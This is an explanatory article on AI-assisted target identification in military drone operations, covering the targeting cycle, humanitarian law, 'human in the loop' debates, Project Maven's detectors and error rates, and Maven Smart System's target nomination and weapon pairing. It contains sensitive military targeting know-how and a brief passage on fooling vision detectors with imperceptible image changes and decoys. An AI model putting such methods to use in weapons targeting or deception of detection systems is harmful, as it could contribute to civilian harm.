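# AI-assisted target identification in military drone operations and the place of human judgement

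## How a drone image becomes a strike, and who decides at each step

AI-assisted target identification is the use of trained software to pick out military objects in drone and satellite images. Some systems also propose which objects to attack and with which weapon, and some weapons can find and strike a target by themselves once a person has switched them on. Armed forces turned to the software largely because they had more video than their staff could watch. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

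Much of the public dispute is about how far software may prepare or make the decision to use force, and what a person has to know before agreeing to it. Governments have discussed rules for the most autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported in November 2026 that they still disagree on whether new rules should be legally binding. Software can enter at several points between the image and the strike, where different people are responsible for different judgements, though the public argument tends to treat it as a single thing. The simplest way to see those points is to follow one object from image to strike.

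### One truck, from the first image to the damage report

In an invented case, a surveillance drone circles above a contested district. A pilot flies it from a ground station, and a sensor operator beside them steers the camera. A canvas-backed truck leaves a farm and heads for a town half an hour away. Intelligence staff believe the enemy moves rockets in trucks like this one.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a United States manual on joint targeting, sets out six steps for a target that turns up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the targeting cycle or the kill chain, and NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) has almost the same list. Doctrine describes how staffs should work, and commanders may depart from it when they judge the circumstances exceptional, so readers cannot tell from it how a particular strike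 went.

Finding starts with collection, before the truck appears. Intelligence staff choose which roads to watch, and the sensor operator needs to know those priorities and what would deserve a second look. Detection comes when a person or program picks out a vehicle in the picture. An image analyst, who may be on another continent, then classifies it as, for example, an army cargo truck, a farm lorry or a water tanker. The analyst has to know how such vehicles look from above, how much detail the camera can resolve at that height, and who else uses the road. The manual's term for a detection that merits this attention is an "emerging target". Staff can keep looking at it, hand it to the slower process for planned targets, discard it, enter it on the no-strike list or move it to the next step.

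An analyst can correctly classify an object as a truck, and even identify the model, but still be wrong about the rockets. Positive identification is the judgement that this truck is the intended lawful target. In the American sequence, it comes out of the fix step, after staff have turned more sensors on the object and compared the results. The evidence might include a radio intercept from the farm or earlier video of men loading long crates. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine specifying that positive identification belongs in this step for fast-moving cases like this one. The fix also produces coordinates accurate enough for a weapon and an estimate of how long the opportunity will last, which here means the time left before the truck reaches the town.

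The crew then has to keep the truck in view. If it passes under a bridge and two similar trucks come out, the crew can no longer treat either one as the identified truck. Staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step as well.

Most of the decisions are made in the step called "target" in military doctrine. A targeting officer nominates the truck as a candidate for attack and proposes a weapon. Operations staff validate the nomination by checking that hitting the truck serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire), and that the truck is not on any list of protected or restricted objects. Specialists estimate the collateral damage, which is the harm the proposed weapon would do to nearby civilians and their property. A military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate in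 American usage, gives advice and needs to see the grounds for the identification and whatever anyone knows about the people in and around the truck. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike. That person needs all the information the others had, plus some sense of how sure they were and of the consequences of letting the truck go.

After approval, the order goes to whichever aircraft will fire. The crew keep checking the truck and its surroundings because the facts behind the decision may change in the last minute, for example if the truck pulls up beside a bus. The first stage of assessment after the strike confirms whether the weapon hit and estimates the damage, but finding out whether there were any rockets is a separate task.

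The cycle can be quick and involve few people, and its steps can run in parallel. Where one system can both identify a target and attack it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff foresee "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process", and they note that a single aircraft with sensors and weapons may carry a target through every step. An armed drone is such an aircraft, so the analyst, the targeting officer and the lawyer may have only minutes to assess the truck, or may have done their part beforehand by settling the rules that the crew applies.

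### What the law requires

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, under the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), govern the lawyer's advice and the commander's decision. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold that law, applies these duties to AI as to every other means of warfare.

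Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An army truck is a military objective by its nature. A farmer's truck becomes one through its use if it is carrying rockets, and may stop being one once the rockets are gone. Under the treaty definition that the Joint Chiefs of Staff quote, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States interprets this broadly to include objects that sustain a war as well as those used to fight it, so an American lawyer might accept as a target a load of oil that pays for the enemy's weapons, where lawyers elsewhere would not.

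Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the truck will be in the town market when the missile lands, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to the people shopping there against the advantage of destroying the rockets. There is no formula for "excessive". The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

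Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker can feasibly take to spare civilians. For example, someone might check the identification again, wait until the truck is on open road, or pick a smaller warhead. The duty to take them lasts as long as the attack does, so if it becomes apparent that the truck is not a lawful target, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

The legal duties in a strike on a truck depend on its load, its driver, the bystanders and what the commander hopes to gain, and the word "truck" on a screen gives none of this information. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC held that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

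### Three uses of AI on the same truck

In its most limited use, the software draws a box around a truck in the drone video and labels it. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and it can mistake something else, such as a farm shed, for a truck or miss a real one. A person still has to work out what the truck is doing and whether an attack is permitted.

Software can also recommend the truck for attack by adding it to a list of candidate targets. It may also assign the truck a priority and match it with an aircraft and a missile. Software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes is called a decision-support system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put targeting automation in this category and warn against relying on it for expertise. In their example, a user who doesn't know a weather feed's weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has checked it, may make a risky decision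 based on expired data. The ICRC says that careful use of such software might reveal signs of civilians near the truck, or identify a weapon that would harm fewer of them, provided the data are good.

The third use is to let the weapon select and attack the truck. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol twenty kilometres of road and attack vehicles of a certain kind. The ICRC calls the description loaded into such a weapon a "target profile", which might be a shape, a heat signature or a speed. When the truck fits the profile, the drone attacks it without further human involvement, and the commander may never have seen it. A drone used this way is an autonomous weapon system. In its position on these weapons, the ICRC (2021) stressed that the user does not know which specific target the weapon will hit, or precisely when and where.

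Autonomy in this sense depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target, not on whether the weapon uses AI. Some autonomous weapons, including air-defence systems, run on simple rules, while a drone may use AI to navigate and leave every decision about force to its pilot. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because software feeds it information, so long as there is a human decision-maker. A drone is close to the boundary if a pilot selects the truck but the software must then keep track of it and fly the last stretch unaided.

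In an operations room, marking an object can have much the same effect as recommending it for attack, even though a box only shows where the object is and a nomination proposes that somebody consider attacking it. Suppose there are forty vehicles in the drone's view and a box around one of them, a truck. The analyst looks at the truck, the sensor operator zooms in on it, other sensors turn towards it, and someone starts to estimate how long it will stay in the open. Nobody has recommended anything, yet the truck is well into the targeting cycle and the thirty-nine other vehicles are not. If the rockets are in one of those, nothing on anybody's screen will show that they were missed.

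The software is also meant to direct attention. Maven Smart System, the American platform that CSIS describes, flags objects of interest for analysts to concentrate on. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and orders the strike, all in one interface. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and CSIS describes this checking as quick and straightforward. Its account draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which built the platform. Doctrine already took a similar approach before such interfaces were common. Under the 2018 manual, potential targets leave the find step "detected and nominated for further development", before they have been positively identified.

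Some critics conclude that it is not worth distinguishing systems that identify objects from systems that recommend targets. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement issued by the British campaign group Article 36 in March 2026, puts systems that "generate, identify or recommend targets" in a single category and asks states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are rules for it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, partly supports their concern, noting that decision-support systems often influence decisions significantly, though they do not make them. But a single category obscures a difference between two kinds of error. If a system misidentifies an object in an image, an analyst with a decent view can catch the mistake. A recommendation can be wrong even when the object is correctly identified,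 and catching that takes someone who knows about circumstances the image doesn't show. Only experiments can show how reliably people catch either kind of error, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the standard definitions to a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

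Having a human in the loop means that nothing happens to the truck until somebody approves, but the scrutiny before approval can vary widely. Analysts might watch the farm for three hours and see the crates go in, a second source might agree, and the commander might ask the lawyer about the traffic before saying yes. Alternatively, software could draw a box around the truck, another program could match it with a missile and put it forty-first on a list, and an officer who has seen one still image could click "approve" after eight seconds. Supervision from on the loop varies just as widely. An armed drone might alert its operator that it will attack the truck in twenty seconds unless stopped, and that operator might be watching one drone or a dozen.

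DiNapoli, a United States Army lawyer, lists four problems with the "loop" terminology, one of which is that it sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement. He borrows an illustration that Article 36 used in 2014, in which a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, still counts as in the loop. His real-world example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that, as a former operator put it, the arrangement approaches the limits of human reaction. Some writers say that such an operator is really out of the loop. C-RAM is a lenient example because it fires at projectiles, not at a truck with a driver inside.

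Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins. *Principles into Practice*, an essay on military AI ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to the area, finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers itself in. A human is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. The drone patrolling the road is more ambiguous. Its commander chose the road, the hour and the target profile, so a defender of the system can say that a person decided to attack, while a critic can answer that no person ever decided about this truck. James Baker, a former judge whom DiNapoli quotes, goes further than either, arguing that a human is always in the loop somehow because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it.

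DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the loop vocabulary with "meaningful human control", which is also a disputed phrase. Current United States policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The loop labels are still useful only for distinguishing a weapon that waits for approval from one that does not, provided the speaker says which decision the loop contains. Beyond that, one has to ask about the person making the decision. Peter Asaro, an academic and arms-control campaigner whom DiNapoli also cites, wants any lethal decision to rest with a trained and well-informed human who is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. The officer with the still image may well be trained and accountable, but has only eight seconds to deliberate and cannot see from the image what is under the canvas.

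## Project Maven's first software, which labelled objects in drone video

The software that draws a box around a truck in drone video is the oldest part of the American programme. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 to get software that could find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and by December analysts were using an early version in the campaign against the Islamic State. Allen (2017), in an admiring account for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as the department's first attempt to bring commercial-quality deep learning to a combat theatre. Deep learning means training a many-layered network of simple calculations on many examples.

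### More video than anyone could watch

According to Allen, before Maven a team working around the clock could review only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected. Much of the work was tedious, such as counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, discussed the backlog at an intelligence conference in 2017. Trajectory Magazine's report from the conference, *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), said that hiring another thousand analysts was not realistic. Satellite imagery creates the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

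Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the initial task of automating part of the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the fight against the Islamic State. He asked for object detection, classification and alerts, and wrote nothing about choosing targets or weapons. Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Allen thought drone video met that description as long as the software only counted cars. He also pointed out that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and so whether attacking that person is lawful.

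Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project from day to day, said in July 2017 that he hoped it would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI would complement the human operator and would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon".

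Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed the founders for her book *Project Maven* (2026), described their intentions differently. She told The Wire China that for several years even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting", although some of the founders had always had it in mind. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Work had explained that he always pursued AI for the sake of autonomy, both in systems that find targets and pair them with weapons and in drones and other machines. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she said Cukor wanted a white dot on a digital map that an operator could click to get coordinates for an attack.

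These are the memories of people whose project had succeeded, and Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, allows that Manson may sometimes have got a curated version. Still, the founders' public remarks from 2017 don't contradict these memories. Cukor ruled out very little by saying "any time soon". IBTimes UK reported that Shanahan wanted the team to solve a manageable problem, show some early wins and then "start to open Pandora's box".

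### How a detector is made and used

To train a detector, people first go through frames of video by hand, drawing a box around each object of interest and labelling it with its class. Cukor's team began with 38 classes, which he described as the kinds of things the department most needed to find in the fight against the Islamic State. A detector can only assign the classes on its list, so if the list has "truck" but no "water tanker", the software will either label a tanker as a truck or leave it unlabelled.

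Labelling the images took a lot of human labour. By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven, and Allen reported that the team hoped for a million by the end of January. Manson told The Wire China that years of older footage sat in cupboards in forms the team could not use. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. According to Manson, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Labelling errors carry through to everything that follows. Liz O'Sullivan, who left the contractor Clarifai over its Maven work, said in the Military.com article *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding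 Targets* that machine learning can only be as good as its labels.

In training, the network processes a labelled frame and predicts what objects it contains and where they are. A program measures how far the predictions are from the labellers' boxes, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers keep back some labelled frames to test the result. If those frames come from the same flights as the training frames, the engineers can learn little from a good score about how the detector will perform in another country.

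The finished detector draws boxes on each new frame and gives each box a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a 90% chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked the scores against the truth in similar conditions. According to the Military.com article, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave the example of a detector trained on pictures of a missile from one angle. When shown the missile from a different angle, it was right 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%. An analyst who used the score to decide which boxes to check would have skipped boxes that needed checking.

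Somebody also has to set a threshold, the score below which the software shows nothing. With a low threshold, the analyst sees more of the real objects but also more false alarms, such as sheds and farm lorries. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real objects. Only a better detector or better pictures can reduce both kinds of error together.

Video adds another difficulty because each second contains many still frames, and the early software examined each frame separately. A truck whose score hovers around the threshold gets a box in one frame and loses it in the next. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first boxes in Somalia flickered on and off in this way and distracted the operators. Tracking software reduces the flicker by predicting where an object should be in the next frame and linking the new box to the old one. But it can link the wrong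 boxes, as with the pair of similar trucks coming out from under a bridge.

Maven's team connected the detector to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that turns the position of a box in the picture into a location on a map. Shanahan said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that analysts had been doing this by hand. The connection was a sensible way to save them time, and it also gave each detection coordinates, which a targeting officer needs too. The team also had to choose between marking objects with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon or anything else a person was carrying on their shoulder.

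Analysts corrected wrong labels, and engineers used the corrections to improve the software. In the first deployment, they updated it six times in about eight days. A weakness of this method is that when the software misses an object, there is no box for analysts to correct. Unless someone also reviews footage that the software left unmarked, the corrections will mostly concern false alarms.

### Ten thousand vehicles and 244 boxes

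A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the objects it marks. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers, and the detector marks 90% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles. It would mark 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles, so about 82% of its marks would be wrong.

The detector marks 45 of the 50 launchers. It also wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,950 vehicles, or 199. The analyst therefore gets 244 boxes labelled "launcher", of which 45, or about 18%, are right. The detector mislabels only a small share of the ordinary vehicles, but there are so many of them that the false detections far outnumber the correct ones.

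An official could truthfully describe this detector in several ways. It finds 90% of launchers (its recall), 18% of its boxes are correct (its precision), and it classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly (its accuracy, about 98%). A program that never marked anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, but would find no launchers. A claim that a detector is "80% accurate" is therefore close to useless unless the reader knows what the 80% is a share of.

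If the analyst raises the threshold so that the detector marks 70% of launchers and 0.2% of other vehicles, it finds 35 launchers and adds about 20 false alarms. Roughly 64% of its boxes are then right, but it misses ten more launchers than before. Precision also depends on what share of the vehicles in view are launchers, so a detector tested on an armoured column will be less precise over a town, where targets are rarer. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the detector at its original threshold would mark 4,500 of them and 100 other vehicles, and about 98% of its boxes would be right.

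Whether 18% is good enough depends on how people use the boxes. At 30 seconds per vehicle, an analyst would need about 83 hours to check all 10,000 vehicles, but only about two hours to check the 244 boxes. That makes the software very useful for sorting video that nobody would otherwise watch. But if a commander treated each box as a positive identification, more than four in five of the resulting attacks would hit something other than a launcher. In either case, the five missed launchers stay unmarked among the other 9,756 vehicles.

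### Why performance falls in a new place

A detector learns whatever features separate the classes in its training examples, and these may not be the features a person would pick. If most of the tanks in the training frames stand on pale sand with a hard shadow beside them, the network may learn to respond partly to the sand and the shadow. Its score would then drop without them, even though a soldier would still recognise the tank.

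Maven's team trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the site of its first deployment had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. Shanahan said that the software still worked, but that the first five days in a new place were spent refining it. Later moves were harder. In the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different, and Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives the same models' accuracy in Afghanistan as 70%.

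By 2022, Maven was also analysing satellite images. In Ukraine that year, the software handled both snow and tanks poorly. It could not detect when a tank had lost its turret, so it could not help assess damage after a strike. Manson reports that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite pictures, including images of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain their models. The scores began to recover, but retraining took time, which may be scarce in the opening days of a war.

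Object size and image quality also matter. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while director of NGA, compared the task with that of an airport passport camera. He said a traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view, while a military object takes up a tiny fraction of a satellite or drone image. Manson found that if a boat had only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

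An enemy will also try to cause errors deliberately. Camouflage breaks up an object's outline and leads to misses, while decoys lead to false alarms. In late 2020, soldiers and marines on an exercise used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable tank was their intended target, but an enemy could use the same object as a decoy to draw a missile. Allen warned in 2017 that someone could reliably fool the software by altering an image in ways the human eye cannot detect. Cruder methods sometimes work too. The Military.com article describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

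More varied training data is the usual remedy, but there may be no footage of rare objects to label. For VIGILANT, a separate Air Force programme, the contractor was to build three-dimensional models of such objects and make artificial training images from them. This can help the software find an object that no camera has filmed. But if the modellers are wrong about what, say, a hidden weapons plant looks like, the images will reproduce their mistake, and an analyst checking the result may share their assumption.

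### What the published figures show

The first field figures appeared in December 2017, when Government Executive reported that the software had correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week of updates. The article said the trials took place at an undisclosed location in the Middle East and mentioned no independent test.

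Manson's account of the first deployment is much less flattering. She places it in Somalia, though it is unclear whether she means the same site. The special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. Maven sent a drone video specialist, who persuaded them to try again and helped adjust the software. During a live raid, it then marked a person hiding in bushes whom no one watching had noticed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to Kraus, who cites Manson's book.

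The later figure, the share of detections that were wrong, need not contradict the official 80%, since a detector can recognise most of the objects in view even when most of its boxes are mistakes. The official figure was for objects "correctly" identified, a term left undefined. The share of wrong detections better indicates what the software was like to use. The analysts at least had the video in front of them and could check a doubtful box or turn the software off.

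Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no baseline for human performance at first and struggled to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. Team members also thought the comparison somewhat unfair, because software can search areas that no human team could cover and pass what it finds to people for checking. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people have time to check and that the software finds enough to be worth their attention, which it initially did not in Somalia.

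In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of soldiers and the software, which involved the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that used Maven in exercises. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, in the Kyiv Independent, relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and the software about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the 84% and 60% but applies them to objects in general. In both versions people did clearly better, though they were still wrong about one time in six. The percentage of tanks correctly identified doesn't measure false alarms, and the figures describe software that is now at least two years old, so they are a poor guide to what the detectors can do in 2026.

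Newer figures are harder to find, and some measure other things, such as speed. Whitworth, the head of the agency that runs the software, told a conference in May 2025 that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". *The world this wiki*, a third-hand web digest, gives about ten wrong detections per square kilometre in Ukraine, long after the software arrived there, which would mean about a thousand in a district ten kilometres square. It would be unwise to rely on that figure, but a commander needs this kind of count of false alarms by area.

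NGA began assessing models more formally in August 2024, when it launched a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The agency later announced that it had set evaluation criteria, introduced a standard "model card" and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is better evidence of performance than a general's recollection of the trials. Its value to an analyst will depend on whether the tests cover the terrain, season and camera at hand, and whether they count false alarms.

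Some specialists think the argument about accuracy is out of date. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for being slow to adopt it. SCSP is referring to two tasks, spotting changes against a known baseline and following objects such as vehicles, ships and launchers over time. It may well be right about well-photographed areas with a long record of images, but Manson's reporting on Chinese warships suggests accuracy is still a problem. The Americans began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of these ships, and have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it.

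People involved in the work told Manson that they might accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses at sea hits water rather than civilians. This reasoning holds only if civilian ships have left the area.

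## Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and weapons

By itself, a detector helps only one person in the targeting cycle, the analyst watching the video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this limit in a March 2026 talk at a Palantir conference, transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*. The Maven team had already installed its software almost everywhere it could when it ran an exercise called Scarlet Dragon with the 18th Airborne Corps. It found the operations centre working from whiteboards, still pictures and PowerPoint slides. People were moving detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems, so a strike still took hours to arrange. Stanley said the real problem was how staff made decisions, and that the team had been working on the wrong one.

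Maven Smart System grew out of this work. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the detectors, and "Maven Smart System" for the software that combines their output with other intelligence and carries a target through to a strike. Manson told Hendrix that after Google left the project in 2018, Cukor took his idea of a clickable map to Palantir, which developed a pilot over six months in competition with other companies.

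### From a yellow box to a damage report

The public knows the interface mainly from demonstrations, and Stanley gave one of the fullest at the supplier's own event. Flecto's captions for his screens appear to be machine-generated, so the button names and figures are less certain than the order of the steps.

Maven's user starts with a map, which in 2024 drew on 179 data sources in the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to CSIS. The sources available to such a system include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the user can switch them on and off. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The software can draw a yellow box around an object that nobody has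 recorded, but a blue outline around a clinic depends on someone having recorded the clinic and kept the record up to date.

A person first picks a detection and decides whether its label is right. In the demonstration, Stanley narrowed the potential targets to one car in a car park, according to a press report on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). He turned a detection into a target with, in his words, "left click, right click, left click". As he did so, the screen showed vehicles from above with boxes around them, and a menu with the entry "Nominate to board". These clicks nominate the target and take a couple of seconds. Somebody still has to establish whose car it is and whether attacking it would be lawful, which Stanley did not show.

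The target then becomes a card on a board like those office teams use to track tasks. Stanley said each column produces a different type of decision. Flecto lists the columns as deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending damage assessment and complete. In military usage, "deliberate" targets are planned and "dynamic" targets turn up during operations. None of the column names refers to positive identification, legal advice or an estimate of civilian harm.

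Staff may do all of that within the first two columns. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers filtering the candidates down to lawful, valid targets and sending a request up the chain of command for approval. A speaker with ten minutes would naturally hurry past these steps, but they are where a person's judgement matters most, so the demonstration is a poor guide to how much checking happens in practice.

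The software next proposes a weapon, a step called pairing. It compares the aircraft, vehicles and other assets within reach and ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Users can adjust how much each criterion counts. Suppose each option gets a score out of 1 for speed and another for how well its weapon suits the target. A jet four minutes away with a large bomb scores 0.9 and 0.4, and a drone eleven minutes away with a small missile scores 0.5 and 0.9. The jet ranks first by 0.75 to 0.62 if speed makes up 70% of the total, but the drone ranks first by 0.78 to 0.55 if the weapon's suitability does. An officer who looks only at the top match will not notice that settings someone chose earlier determined which option ranked first.

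The criteria in Flecto's captions do not include expected harm to civilians. CSIS says the interface brings in information about civilian populations, so an officer can weigh it, but it apparently isn't part of the ranking.

In the demonstration, the top match for the target was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds away. The card labelled the target "Computer Vision Detection". A user who has chosen an option can order the strike from the same screen. Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes an officer who either authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval. If a real card's label were no more specific than the one in the demonstration, that officer would learn from it how the target was found but not what it was.

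After the strike, staff watch the result on video and fill in or check a damage assessment. Stanley's example read "destroyed" and "no collateral damage", each with a figure above 95%. It is unclear whether a person or the software supplied those figures. Overhead video can show a burnt-out car much more clearly than it can show who was behind a nearby wall.

Manson, who saw an unclassified demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps, told Hendrix that people had been present at six points in the unit's decision cycle. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir did not announce until November 2024 that it would bring a leading large language model to classified networks.

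### Questions in plain language

Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can answer questions and draft documents. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) explains that they let people use Maven by typing ordinary English, which opens it to many more users. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon is replacing Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

The best evidence of what the models do is Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed. One tool, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. The models also support a library of rules about the intelligence that staff may share with allies. These descriptions could cover anything from summarising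 a report to proposing what to bomb, but the passages CSIS quotes do not mention choosing targets.

In a Palantir demonstration video from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and advances the plan in the same window. The video showed an invented scenario and features that Palantir was still planning. A company blog post from March 2026 describes software agents, language models that can carry out tasks using other programs. In one example, an agent takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends what to do next.

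Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that the models can also process thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. He adds that the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. This would make the language model central to target nomination, but Klare gives no source for these claims. Vision of Humanity describes a more limited role for Claude, turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Both accounts could be true if they describe different users.

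eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports on a Justice Department filing from June 2026, which included sworn testimony from Stanley about a government version of Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI. The government was defending gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had an interest in showing how much the armed forces needed the model. "Helped direct" in the title could mean ranking targets or editing a briefing.

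A pattern that a language model finds is harder to check than a box on a video. Suppose a model reads the output of the missile-launcher detector described earlier, most of whose boxes were false alarms, and reports that launchers are gathering around a certain village. The local farmers may own a kind of lorry that the detector confuses with a launcher, in which case the boxes would cluster around the village even though no launchers were gathering there. To discover the mistake, an analyst would have to check the individual boxes, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

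### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Advocates of the system usually cite its speed, most often with a figure from Probasco's study. She wrote that roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven Smart System could match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American targeting cell for urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Army built the software and deliberately left out operational details. The study does not define "performance", and it gives no number of targets, times or mistakes for either group. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was practising, with the suppliers' engineers available to help. The software may well have saved a great deal of telephoning and retyping, but the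 study does not support treating "a hundred times fewer people" as a measurement. Vision of Humanity repeats the claim as a finding about equal workloads, which is more than Probasco wrote.

A second figure has changed in the same way. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped for a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth described the system in March 2026 as able to generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That is much easier to achieve, because a computer can generate recommendations without using the human time that decisions require. Vision of Humanity suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has seemingly confirmed that the forces reached the Army's goal. In the remarks it quotes, he says that processes that once took hours or days now take seconds,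 but he gives no number of decisions.

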